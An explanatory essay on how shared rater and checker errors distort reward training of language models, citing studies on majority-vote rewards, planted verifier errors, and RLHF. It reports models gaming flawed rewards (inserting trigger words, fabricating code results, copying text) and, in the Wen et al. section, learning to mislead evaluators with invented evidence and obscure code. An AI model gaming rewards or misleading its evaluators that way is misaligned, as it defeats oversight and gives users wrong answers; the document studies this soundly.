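Adding raters reduces only the errors they don't share. Training on more outputs reduces only the errors that follow no pattern from one output to the next. If every rater misremembers the date of a battle, adding raters won't help, but the mistake affects only the few outputs that mention the battle. If every rater favours short answers, neither more raters nor more outputs will remove the error.

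### Coders who overuse one label

Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to show how patterned mistakes can mislead both a learning system and the person testing it. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five correct labels, all about equally common. A simulated coder labelled the items, making some mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items to predict the coder's labels from the feature, and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored each test against the coder's labels, as developers normally do, and again against the correct labels, which developers don't have. They repeated this with features that predicted the label weakly or strongly, and with 200 levels of coder error that gave kappas from 0 to 1.

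When the coder's mistakes were random, the network was better than its measured score, because the test counted an error each time the network correctly labeled an item that the coder had got wrong. The network could ignore random mistakes even when kappa was very low, because they had no pattern to learn.

When the coder instead overused the least common label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same bias, so the measured score was too high. With a very strong feature, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderate or strong feature, it happened at kappa values that researchers usually tolerate, and with a weak one it could happen even above 0.8.

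Suppose each of five labels is correct for a fifth of the items, and the feature is unrelated to which label is correct. Two coders independently mislabel a random 10% of the items that belong under the other four labels as "agreement". Their kappa is 0.82. "Agreement" makes up 28% of each coder's labels, so a network that always outputs "agreement" scores 28% against either coder's labels, although it is right only 20% of the time. If both coders mislabelled the same items, kappa would be 1 and the network would still score 28%.

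Reidsma and Carletta consider this mistake realistic. A listener's "yeah" can express agreement or only show attention, and a coder may strongly favour one reading. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite an experiment by Reidsma and op den Akker in which a classifier trained on one person's labels matched that person's test labels much better than somebody else's. Testing on another person's labels can therefore reveal a habit that only the first person has, but not one that both people share.

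Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's label is related to the other's. If one coder often labels rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels both kinds correctly, the same pair of labels will keep turning up. The test needs more than two possible labels, because when raters can only accept or reject an answer, one rater's verdict on a disputed answer always determines the other's. Reidsma and Carletta warn that the test can also miss patterns, for example when too few items have labels from both coders.

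Agreement between two coders can't reveal an error that both make on the same items, because they don't disagree about those items. Such errors can be common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

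### Rewarding the most common answer

Some developers use agreement itself as the reward. With majority-vote rewards, a system answers the same mathematics problem many times, and its most common final answer is used in place of an answer key. Outputs with that answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately analyses two reasons why the most common answer can be wrong. A wrong answer may win a small vote by luck, which a larger vote makes less likely. The system may also give a wrong answer more often than the right one, in which case a larger vote makes the wrong result more likely. If a problem has two possible answers and the system gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote among five outputs picks the right answer 68% of the time, and a vote among 101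 does so 98% of the time. If the system gives the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 2%. Wang and colleagues point out that a decisive wrong majority can look just as reliable as a right one, so developers generally need outside supervision to detect it.

Training on these votes often works anyway. *TTRL* (2025) reports that training a small Qwen model on the MATH-500 questions, without their answers, raised its score on the same questions from 32.7% to 73.0%. One reason is that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. If the right answer is 12 and the vote picks 15, an output that says 9 still correctly gets a 0. On a harder competition, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. However, when most outputs are wrong, giving every output a 0 would also be mostly correct.

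### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer another explanation, based on how training combines many problems. Training adjusts a system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each problem in a batch pushes those parameters slightly, and the update is the sum of the pushes. Since all problems share the parameters, most of the change in how the system answers one problem comes from the others. In batches of 64 or 128 problems, a problem's own push accounted for less than 1% of that change. In one batch, the vote picked a wrong answer for 76 problems, but according to a first-order estimate, the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

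A wrong label therefore matters mainly through what it adds to the whole update. To measure this, Wilson and colleagues computed the update from the flawed reward and the update from correct labels on the same outputs, and split the first into two parts:

flawed update = (1 − β) × correct update + sideways part

The coefficient β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the correct update that is lost because the reward is flawed. The misdirection is the length of the sideways part, which is at right angles to the correct update, divided by the length of the correct update. For example, if the correct update is a walk of 100 metres north and the flawed one is a walk of 80 metres north and 30 metres east, the shrinkage is 0.2 and the misdirection is 0.3.

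Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so it mainly slows training unless something else, such as a KL penalty, opposes the reward. Misdirection changes what the system learns. Random flips at rate ε cause an average shrinkage of 2ε, which leaves the same factor of 1 − 2ε as before. Their sideways parts average to zero.

### What a larger batch cancels

The sum of many pushes depends on whether they point the same way. A hundred pushes of equal length in unrelated directions add up to about ten times the length of one, because they mostly cancel. A hundred pushes in the same direction add up to a hundred times the length of one. For *B* pushes of equal length, the length of the sum is

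length of one push × √(*B* × (1 + (*B* − 1) × ρ))

where ρ is the average cosine between pairs of pushes. It is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. When ρ is 0, the sum grows as the square root of *B*. When ρ is positive, even if it is small, the sum grows almost in proportion to *B* once the batch is much larger than 1/ρ.

The pushes from correct labels share a direction. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the main model Wilson and colleagues studied, these pushes had a ρ of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors from majority voting had a ρ of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a completely random reward. The useful part of the update therefore grows faster than the errors as the batch gets larger.

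The next table applies their formula to an invented case in which 30% of the problems have wrong labels. The errors are as long as the correct pushes, which have a ρ of 0.02. The errors either point in unrelated directions or share a direction as strongly as the correct pushes do.

| Problems in the batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors | Misdirection, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
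| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 65,536 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

In a small batch, the two kinds of error look almost the same. In a large one, unrelated errors nearly vanish, while shared errors level off at

share of wrong labels × relative length of errors × √(ρ of errors / ρ of correct pushes)

which is 0.3 × 1 × 1 here. No batch size gets below that floor.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman report that, in theory, human labels can impose a similar lower limit on error. When the hard items on which coders guess resemble one another, one popular learning algorithm can keep misclassifying a constant proportion of easy items, however much data it is trained on.

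### The same number of errors with and without a pattern

Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of two updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A plain cosine can be misleading because each update depends on which problems are in the batch. Even two updates from correct labels on different problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model.

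The researchers therefore split the problems into halves and applied Spearman's correction for attenuation to the updates:

corrected cosine = cosine(flawed, correct) / √(cosine(correct, correct) × cosine(flawed, flawed))

Each cosine compares an update from one half with an update from the other. The corrected cosine estimates how closely the two updates would align in a very large batch. For majority voting on a smaller Qwen model, it is 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 0.997. Sampling error can make it slightly greater than 1.

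They then corrupted the correct labels for that model's outputs in two ways. One flipped labels at random. The other flipped the same proportion but chose the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, so the reward favoured short answers on every problem.

| Wrong labels | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
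| 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Flipping labels at random did not change the direction of the expected update, although the estimate at 31% wrong labels was too noisy for a confidence interval. With the length rule, the expected update was 73 degrees away from the correct one at 20% wrong labels and slightly more than 90 degrees away at 31%.

Misdirection alone can't reverse an update, because a sideways step neither helps nor undoes progress. The shrinkage must therefore have been greater than 1, meaning that the errors cancelled more than the whole correct update, whereas random flips at the same rate would have left about 38% of it. The choice of outputs may explain part of this difference. The training method adds up the contributions from every word of an output, so long outputs probably affect the update more, and the rule reversed the rewards of the longest right answers. The labels it flipped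 may therefore have carried more weight than the same number flipped at random.

A program produced these labels, but the comparison is directly relevant to choosing raters by their agreement. If half the outputs are right, two raters who each flip 20% of their verdicts at random have a kappa of 0.36, while two who both follow the length rule have a kappa of 1. A developer who chose the second pair for its reliability would train the system mostly in the wrong direction.

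Shared errors are not always so harmful. Wilson and colleagues also tested a learned reward model on the same outputs. Its errors had a ρ of 0.054, higher than the length rule's 0.043, but its corrected cosine was 0.982, an angle of only 11 degrees. ρ shows whether errors accumulate, but the damage also depends on how large they are and whether they point sideways or backwards. A shared bias is therefore not enough reason to reject a reward model.

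### Matching updates, different results

Wilson and colleagues measured the corrected cosine between majority-vote and correct updates on five models, and it was 1 within the margin of error on all of them. It was still 1 after 20 steps of training on Qwen3-4B-Base. Yet the two rewards produced different systems, which should not happen if every update matched exactly.

The researchers trained that model on the same problems with each reward and tested both versions on MATH-500. When they took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training with majority voting and to 84.5% after training with correct labels. The accuracy of single answers rose by similar amounts, 23.7 and 26.2 points. Training with majority voting had mostly made the model give its most common answer more consistently.

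It also corrected some of those most common answers. Of 66 difficult test problems where the most common answer had been wrong, 13 (20%) had a right one after 20 steps. About 7% would have changed just from drawing new samples. The system had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from what it learned on others.

Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not clearly close the gap with correct labels, which suggests that misdirection within each batch wasn't the cause. The errors may instead accumulate from step to step. Majority-vote errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the correct updates and 0.001 for a random reward. Over nine steps, they added up only slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and the experiment doesn't show that this accounts for the whole gap.

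Errors should accumulate faster when a system sees the same problems repeatedly. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems while three models trained on majority votes over fixed sets of questions. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Neither figure counts problems that a model already solved sometimes and learned to solve reliably, so comparing the two makes the method look worse than it was. With a small Llama model on MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems while average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

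Lin and colleagues found that once a wrong answer had become the majority answer to a problem, the majority rarely became correct again. The batch argument helps explain why. The error on one problem may be unrelated to the errors on others, but if the problem returns on every pass, its error pushes in much the same direction each time. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail in such cases, and also when many people share a misconception.

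Labels also lose value as the system changes. When Wilson and colleagues replaced the current system's votes with the untrained model's, the labels were almost as accurate but delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current votes. This may partly explain why Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, which came from the untrained model, did lasting harm.

Wilson and colleagues took all their measurements on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Their training runs used only one model, from a family that can improve even with random rewards, and lasted no more than 26 steps. They compared raw updates, whereas the training algorithm rescales updates before applying them. Most importantly for the question of agreement, they used no human raters, so their results don't show how far people's shared errors point in one direction. A researcher could find out by having ordinary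 raters and experts judge the same outputs and computing the corrected cosine between the two resulting updates.

Even a high corrected cosine would describe only the system's current outputs. As training continues, the system can produce more of whatever an error rewards. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that some systematic errors in a verifier delay training, while others make it stall or collapse.

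## When the learner exploits a consistent error

If raters wrongly approved 1% of the answers in a fixed dataset, that share stays at 1% throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the share can grow because the policy keeps producing new outputs to be judged, and training changes what it produces. Suppose 1% of outputs contain a word that always earns the reward, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that word by 1.5. After ten rounds, 37% of outputs contain it, and after twenty, 97% do.

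An error rate measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to the rate later in training. Random errors keep the same rate throughout, but when the error depends on the word, the false positive rate rises from about 1% to nearly 100%, and J falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, this reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same problem. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to outputs that this reward had never scored, and some of the models' own outputs containing "goblin" ended up in later training data.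 The reward wasn't the only influence, since the instructions for the personality also called for playful language.

### Arithmetic with planted errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* follows this process in arithmetic, where a program can compute every right answer. The researchers trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted one error at a time in a correct checker and trained on the flawed rewards, while recording the true reward separately. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems with four outputs per problem, so the models couldn't memorize answers. With the correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

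The researchers sorted the results into four outcomes:

| Outcome | True reward during training | Errors that led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Rises as it does with a correct checker | None, or almost none |
| Delayed | Lags behind the ideal run but ends near it | Random errors; rejecting right answers in a certain format or in English |
| Plateau | Rises, then settles below the ideal run | Accepting answers that are nearly right; accepting any output with "Certainly" |
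| Collapse | Eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero | Accepting any output with "python" |

They then tested the trained models on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
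| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Whether a result counts as a delay or a plateau depends partly on when training stops. OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random, and the paper still classifies this as a delay. The difference between "Certainly" and "python" is much clearer, and it appeared in both models, in repeated runs with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

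### Why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the models began their outputs with it and continued with mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", they wrote something like computer code, which they couldn't run, and then made up its result. For the sum above, one made-up result was −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637.

The researchers call the rewarded word a trigger and measure its usual company with a quantity called conditional advantage:

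conditional advantage = average true advantage of the outputs that contain the trigger

An output's true advantage is its true reward compared with the group's average and scaled as in GRPO. Suppose a policy produces eight outputs for a problem and half are right. Each right output then has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Now compare two words that each appear in four of the eight:

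| | Word in mostly right outputs | Word in mostly wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the word | 3 right, 1 wrong | 1 right, 3 wrong |
| Conditional advantage | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Outputs that earn the flawed reward | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Accuracy if the word spreads to every output | 75% | 25% |

All four outputs with the word earn the reward in either case, so training makes the word more common. If outputs with the word stay as accurate as they were, accuracy moves from 50% towards 75% in one case and 25% in the other. Once every output contains the word, all outputs earn the same reward, so the reward no longer depends on whether the sums are right.

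The trigger's initial frequency matters too, since training can reward only outputs that the policy actually produces. To test both factors, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of OLMo's outputs and trained a separate model with each phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
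|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with right answers. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign at the start as "Reason step by", but the model stopped using it and did almost as well as with a correct checker.

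It is puzzling that a rewarded phrase should die out, because every output that contains it earns full reward and so can never score below its group's average. The explanation probably lies in the groups where the phrase doesn't appear. If outputs are independent, a phrase with a frequency of 5.9% appears in about 22% of groups of four, compared with 42% for a phrase at 12.8%. In the remaining groups, training favours right answers and the patterns that accompany them. As accuracy rises, the phrase also has a smaller reward advantage over honest attempts.

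Gupta and Joshi write that the loss of accuracy follows a phrase's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. The results for the four phrases don't fit this formula well. The product for "reason step by" is only twice the product for "let me verify", yet one model ended with an accuracy of 0.02 and the other with 0.89. A tipping point seems more likely than a proportional effect, but its position is uncertain because each phrase had only one run. The researchers tested no phrases with an initial frequency below 5%, so the experiment doesn't show how rare a harmful trigger must be before a developer can ignore it.

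The same error can harm one model but not another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word had no effect. When "Certainly" was rewarded, that model plateaued at a much lower level than the base models, probably because it could already give many right answers without the word. Systems can also exploit AI judges. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that systems tended to discover a judge's bias sooner when the favoured feature was correlated with good answers.

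### A narrower tolerance that did more harm

A checker that accepts answers within 10% of the right one makes fewer errors if it accepts only those that are too high, or only those that are too low. In experiments, however, this restriction gave worse results than accepting the full range, especially for OLMo.

The likely reason is where the right answer sits in the accepted range. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers scatter around some value with a standard deviation of 4. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, it rewards careless arithmetic, but answers centred on 100 pass about 99% of the time, so the policy gains nothing by shifting them. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, answers centred on 100 pass 49% of the time and answers centred on 105 pass 79% of the time, so the checker rewards overestimates.

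A developer who compared the two checkers on the untrained model's outputs would have found that the narrower one made fewer mistakes, but both checkers' false positive rates later rose to nearly 100%. With the two-sided tolerance, the rise took only about 50 steps, after which almost every output earned the reward and training stalled.

### An error that occurs half the time

The planted errors described so far always occurred when the trigger was present, but the researchers also tried less consistent ones. When the checker accepted wrong outputs containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer ended in complete collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the error occurred 50% of the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker.

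Simple arithmetic suggests why. Among outputs with the trigger, a right answer always earns the reward, and a wrong one earns it with probability *p*. The benefit of getting the sum right is therefore 1 − *p*, which is 0.5 if the error occurs half the time, 0.2 if it occurs 80% of the time and zero if it always occurs. Once the trigger has spread, a learner facing an error that always occurs gets no extra reward for getting the sum right.

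Here the less reliable reward was the safer one. If a developer had run each checker twice on the same wrong "python" outputs, the checker that caused the collapse would have repeated its verdict every time, and the harmless one only half the time. But the harmless checker also made fewer errors, and the resulting lower average reward for wrong answers is enough to explain the result, so the experiment doesn't show that inconsistency itself prevents collapse.

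### Why rejecting right answers usually costs less

Consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning. Such a checker still rewards only right answers, and the policy can avoid the error by presenting its answer differently. When the checker rejected a common equation format, OLMo learned to avoid that format and finished at 93.0%, half a point below the clean run. Random false negatives are harder to avoid, and rejecting half of OLMo's right answers at random lowered its score much more, although a consistent rule would look far worse when tested on the format OLMo used most.

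Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. The true reward in this experiment depended only on the final number, so it didn't measure how much either behavior would hurt a user who wanted a readable answer in English.

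False negatives do more damage when the policy cannot avoid them. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, right or wrong, the policy learns nothing from that subject. Ordinary checking rules can also lower final performance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which naturally occurring false negatives from a rule-based mathematics checker slowed early learning, and the model finished with a score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected them.

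Real checkers may make both kinds of error, and the combined effect can be hard to predict. In one test, the checker accepted any non-English output containing "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the word, and its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

### When the system supplies its own reward

With majority-vote rewards, errors depend directly on the policy, because a wrong answer is rewarded exactly when the system already gives it often. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied the added effect of this dependence. They trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic, adding errors to correct rewards and controlling the amount of error, its direction and how closely it followed the model's own predictions.

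At the same overall error rate, errors that followed the model's predictions did substantially more harm than errors that didn't. False positives also lowered final accuracy more than false negatives did. A false positive makes a wrong answer more probable, whereas a false negative mainly weakens the push towards right answers, though both also misdirect updates somewhat. Feedback that depends on the model's predictions strengthens correct updates when the most common answer is right, but strengthens wrong ones when it isn't.

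Tan and colleagues then trained the model on its own majority votes and corrected some of the resulting rewards. Without corrections, final accuracy was 57.6%. Correcting a random 10% of the false positives raised it to 66.6%, correcting half raised it to 83.1%, and correcting all raised it to 96.0%. Correcting every false negative but no false positives raised it to 74.8%.

These figures exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of error. When a vote picks a wrong answer, every output with that answer is a false positive and every right output is a false negative. The winning answer has at least as many outputs as the right one, so there are usually more false positives to correct. The controlled runs, which held the error rate equal, are better evidence that a false positive does more harm than a false negative.

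The loop can also reverse early progress. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards based on a model's votes or its confidence. All of them reinforced the model's existing preferences, and performance rose and then fell. When it fell depended more on the model's initial tendencies than on the details of the method. Gupta and Joshi report that in one majority-vote run, the proportion of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the proxy reward kept rising. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, which fits the gains from majority voting on MATH-500.

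One remedy is to make the reward depend less on the model it trains. Tan and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different problems, rewarded both using their pooled answers, and merged them at the end. They also adjusted rewards by confidence and dropped some doubtful outputs. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 37.5%, compared with 33.0% when one model learned from its own votes and 38.9% with correct labels. Removing the second model reduced accuracy more than removing any other component they tested. The two copies started out identical, so they could still share errors.

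### Weak tests that did little damage

Consistent false positives don't always become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in the tests for a public collection of Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained a small Qwen model on 250 of the problems, using either these tests or a separate set of about 100 per problem, with five runs of 400 steps for each set.

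The weak tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training, but models trained with the stronger tests were only 0.2 points ahead on new problems, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely, given the data. The proportion of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, because the stronger tests had faults too. Two other model families gave similar results, and doubling the length of training didn't increase the errors.

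The results probably differed from those of the arithmetic experiments because no general trick exploited these errors. "Python" earned the reward on every sum, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem doesn't help with the next. Wrong programs for the same problem also varied. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Right and wrong programs earned the same reward when they passed, so the reward did not steer training toward the wrong ones. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find a shortcut that these small models missed.

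### Occasional use of a correct checker

Developers who can't use a correct checker on every step may still be able to use one occasionally. In the arithmetic experiments, when a correct checker was used on one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. With "python", using it that often only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

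This works because the flawed checker no longer changes the policy once every output contains the trigger. After that, only the steps with the correct checker change it. The models usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, and the flawed checker's false positive rate still rose to 100%. With "python", the flawed steps degrade the model's arithmetic faster than occasional steps with the correct checker can restore it.

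Choosing which problems get correct labels may help. Gupta and Joshi report that correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse in a study of self-rewarding training when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

### What should carry over to human raters

None of these experiments trained a system on human ratings. The feedback effect should still occur with them, because it needs only a feature that raises the reward and that the policy can produce. If raters consistently favour confident answers, a reward model will learn to score them higher, and training will make them more common. Quality should then rise or fall depending on whether confident answers are better or worse than average. A developer could estimate this before training by asking experts to judge a sample of outputs and calculating the conditional advantage of confidence.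 Nobody has shown that such an estimate would predict the outcome with human ratings.

The planted false positives gave a wrong answer full marks, so a right answer could earn no more. A rater who favors confidence is likely to make a smaller error, because a confident right answer should still score higher than a confident wrong one. That makes complete collapse less likely. But the checker's reward was capped at 1, whereas a reward model's score may keep rising as an answer gets longer or more confident, so training could keep pushing the policy toward such answers.

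Disagreement among raters may offer some of the protection that came from an error occurring only half the time. If half the raters fall for a trick, a reward model trained on all their ratings will learn roughly the average and give the trick about half its full bonus. The error will look consistent because the model makes it every time, but a right answer will still earn more. If all the raters fall for the trick, they will agree more, and the right answer's advantage will shrink or disappear.

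Unlike a fixed check, people can change their minds. A rater who enjoyed the first goblin may be tired of goblins by the fiftieth. That reaction can correct the policy only if the developer collects new ratings during training. The arithmetic experiments are a weak guide to how often to collect them, because their correct checker never made a mistake.

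## Human and AI raters who agree and are wrong

Averaging human ratings removes careless slips but not the errors raters share because they take the same shortcuts and enjoy the same things. Few studies measure raters' agreement, their accuracy and also what a system learns from them, so it is unclear whether shared or individual errors are usually larger. In one study of people checking computer programs, the published correlations imply that the two were about equally large.

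### Summaries that copied the article

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early attempt to train a language model on people's choices, produced a summarizer that mostly copied its source text. Raters from the company Scale AI saw four summaries of a news article or a Reddit post and picked the best. After 60,000 ratings, the model copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit.

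The raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people in 84% of the news comparisons and 96% of the Reddit ones. A much simpler method, which copied the first three sentences of the text, did slightly better than the trained model. Raters preferred its summaries to the human ones 89% of the time for news and 97% for Reddit.

When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries or four continuations of a story, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On the Reddit summaries, they agreed with the hired raters 46% of the time. The hired raters may have applied a different standard, made more mistakes, or both.

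The researchers offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that the instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. In a check of 30 summaries from each collection, the trained model was accurate on 29 for news and 26 for Reddit, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But this doesn't explain why raters preferred copies to human-written summaries. The second is that copying is quick to check, so raters who looked mainly for copying could work faster. The researchers were collecting ratings while the model trained, which made quality control harder, and they failed to notice that raters were doing this.

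Whether the raters were wrong depends on what the developer wanted. Their shortcut worked fairly well for judging truthfulness but poorly for judging whether the model could condense a text in its own words. The high win rates couldn't show whether the raters were wrong, because they came from the same pool of raters as the training data, and the researchers call this kind of test "perilous".

### Praise that a learner can collect forever

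People can also agree on feedback that would suit a human learner but misleads a machine. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. After each step, the trainer chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

Many people rewarded each correct step and punished each wrong one. That works if the learner takes a reward to mean "that was right". A learner that tries to collect as much reward as possible can earn more by walking up the path, returning to the start through the garden and setting off again. Each loop earned an average net reward of 1.20. Other people rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could earn rewards by pacing up and down.

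*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, the fuller account by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reports that 36 of the 39 people gave feedback containing at least one profitable loop. They didn't seem to think the punishments would outweigh the praise. When asked, 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

In a later experiment, 180 people used feedback to train six learning algorithms. Two of the algorithms treated feedback as information about which action was correct, and people taught them the whole task. The other four maximized reward. They learned to stay on the path, but people failed to teach any of them the whole task. All four were able to learn it, since a simulated teacher succeeded with all six algorithms by giving a large reward for reaching the house and none for the steps before it.

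Almost every participant made the same mistake here. Each judgement was defensible on its own, but adding them up caused the problem. An AI agent that earns approval for each step of a long task could exploit this kind of loop. A chatbot that receives one rating per complete answer can't, because when there is only one choice to make, both interpretations of the feedback favour the same option.

### More approval without more correct answers

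*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on human approval, makes the system better or only more convincing. The study used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the system chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

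After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Only these final judgements were timed. One of the reward models for reading was trained on people's ratings made without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The programming reward used no human ratings. The researchers noticed that evaluators usually write two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

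| | Reading, untimed ratings | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained reading system invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming system wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the new program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the old one, but the old program's bug was easier to find.

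Evaluators spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. Reinforcement learning itself wasn't the problem either. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the systems gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

In the programming task, two evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63, and an evaluator's verdict correlated with correctness at 0.49. If evaluators had shared no errors, a reliability of 0.63 would have allowed a correlation with correctness of 0.79. The average verdict of a very large number of evaluators would correlate with correctness at roughly 0.62 (0.49 divided by 0.79). In the three-part split of a rating, correctness accounts for about 24% of the variance in the verdicts, shared error for 39% and individual error for 37%. These shares are approximate because the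 split assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which can't be fully true of yes-or-no verdicts.

The two simple tests correlated with an evaluator's verdict at 0.59, almost as closely as another evaluator's verdict did. The reward predicted very well what people would approve, but it also reproduced their oversights.

The reading results are better evidence about human ratings than the programming results, because the researchers designed the programming reward to imitate evaluators. In the reading task, the people the system later misled were not the people who had supplied the ratings, and the two groups worked under different conditions. This suggests that both groups shared a weakness, though short deadlines probably made the evaluators easier to fool. The systems were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

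### Length, confidence and flattery

Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved of flawed answers that were long or assertive, or that matched their own opinions. In one of them, a system trained with a reward model built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer answers of lower quality. Wording can also sway people's judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when the same odds are described as a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

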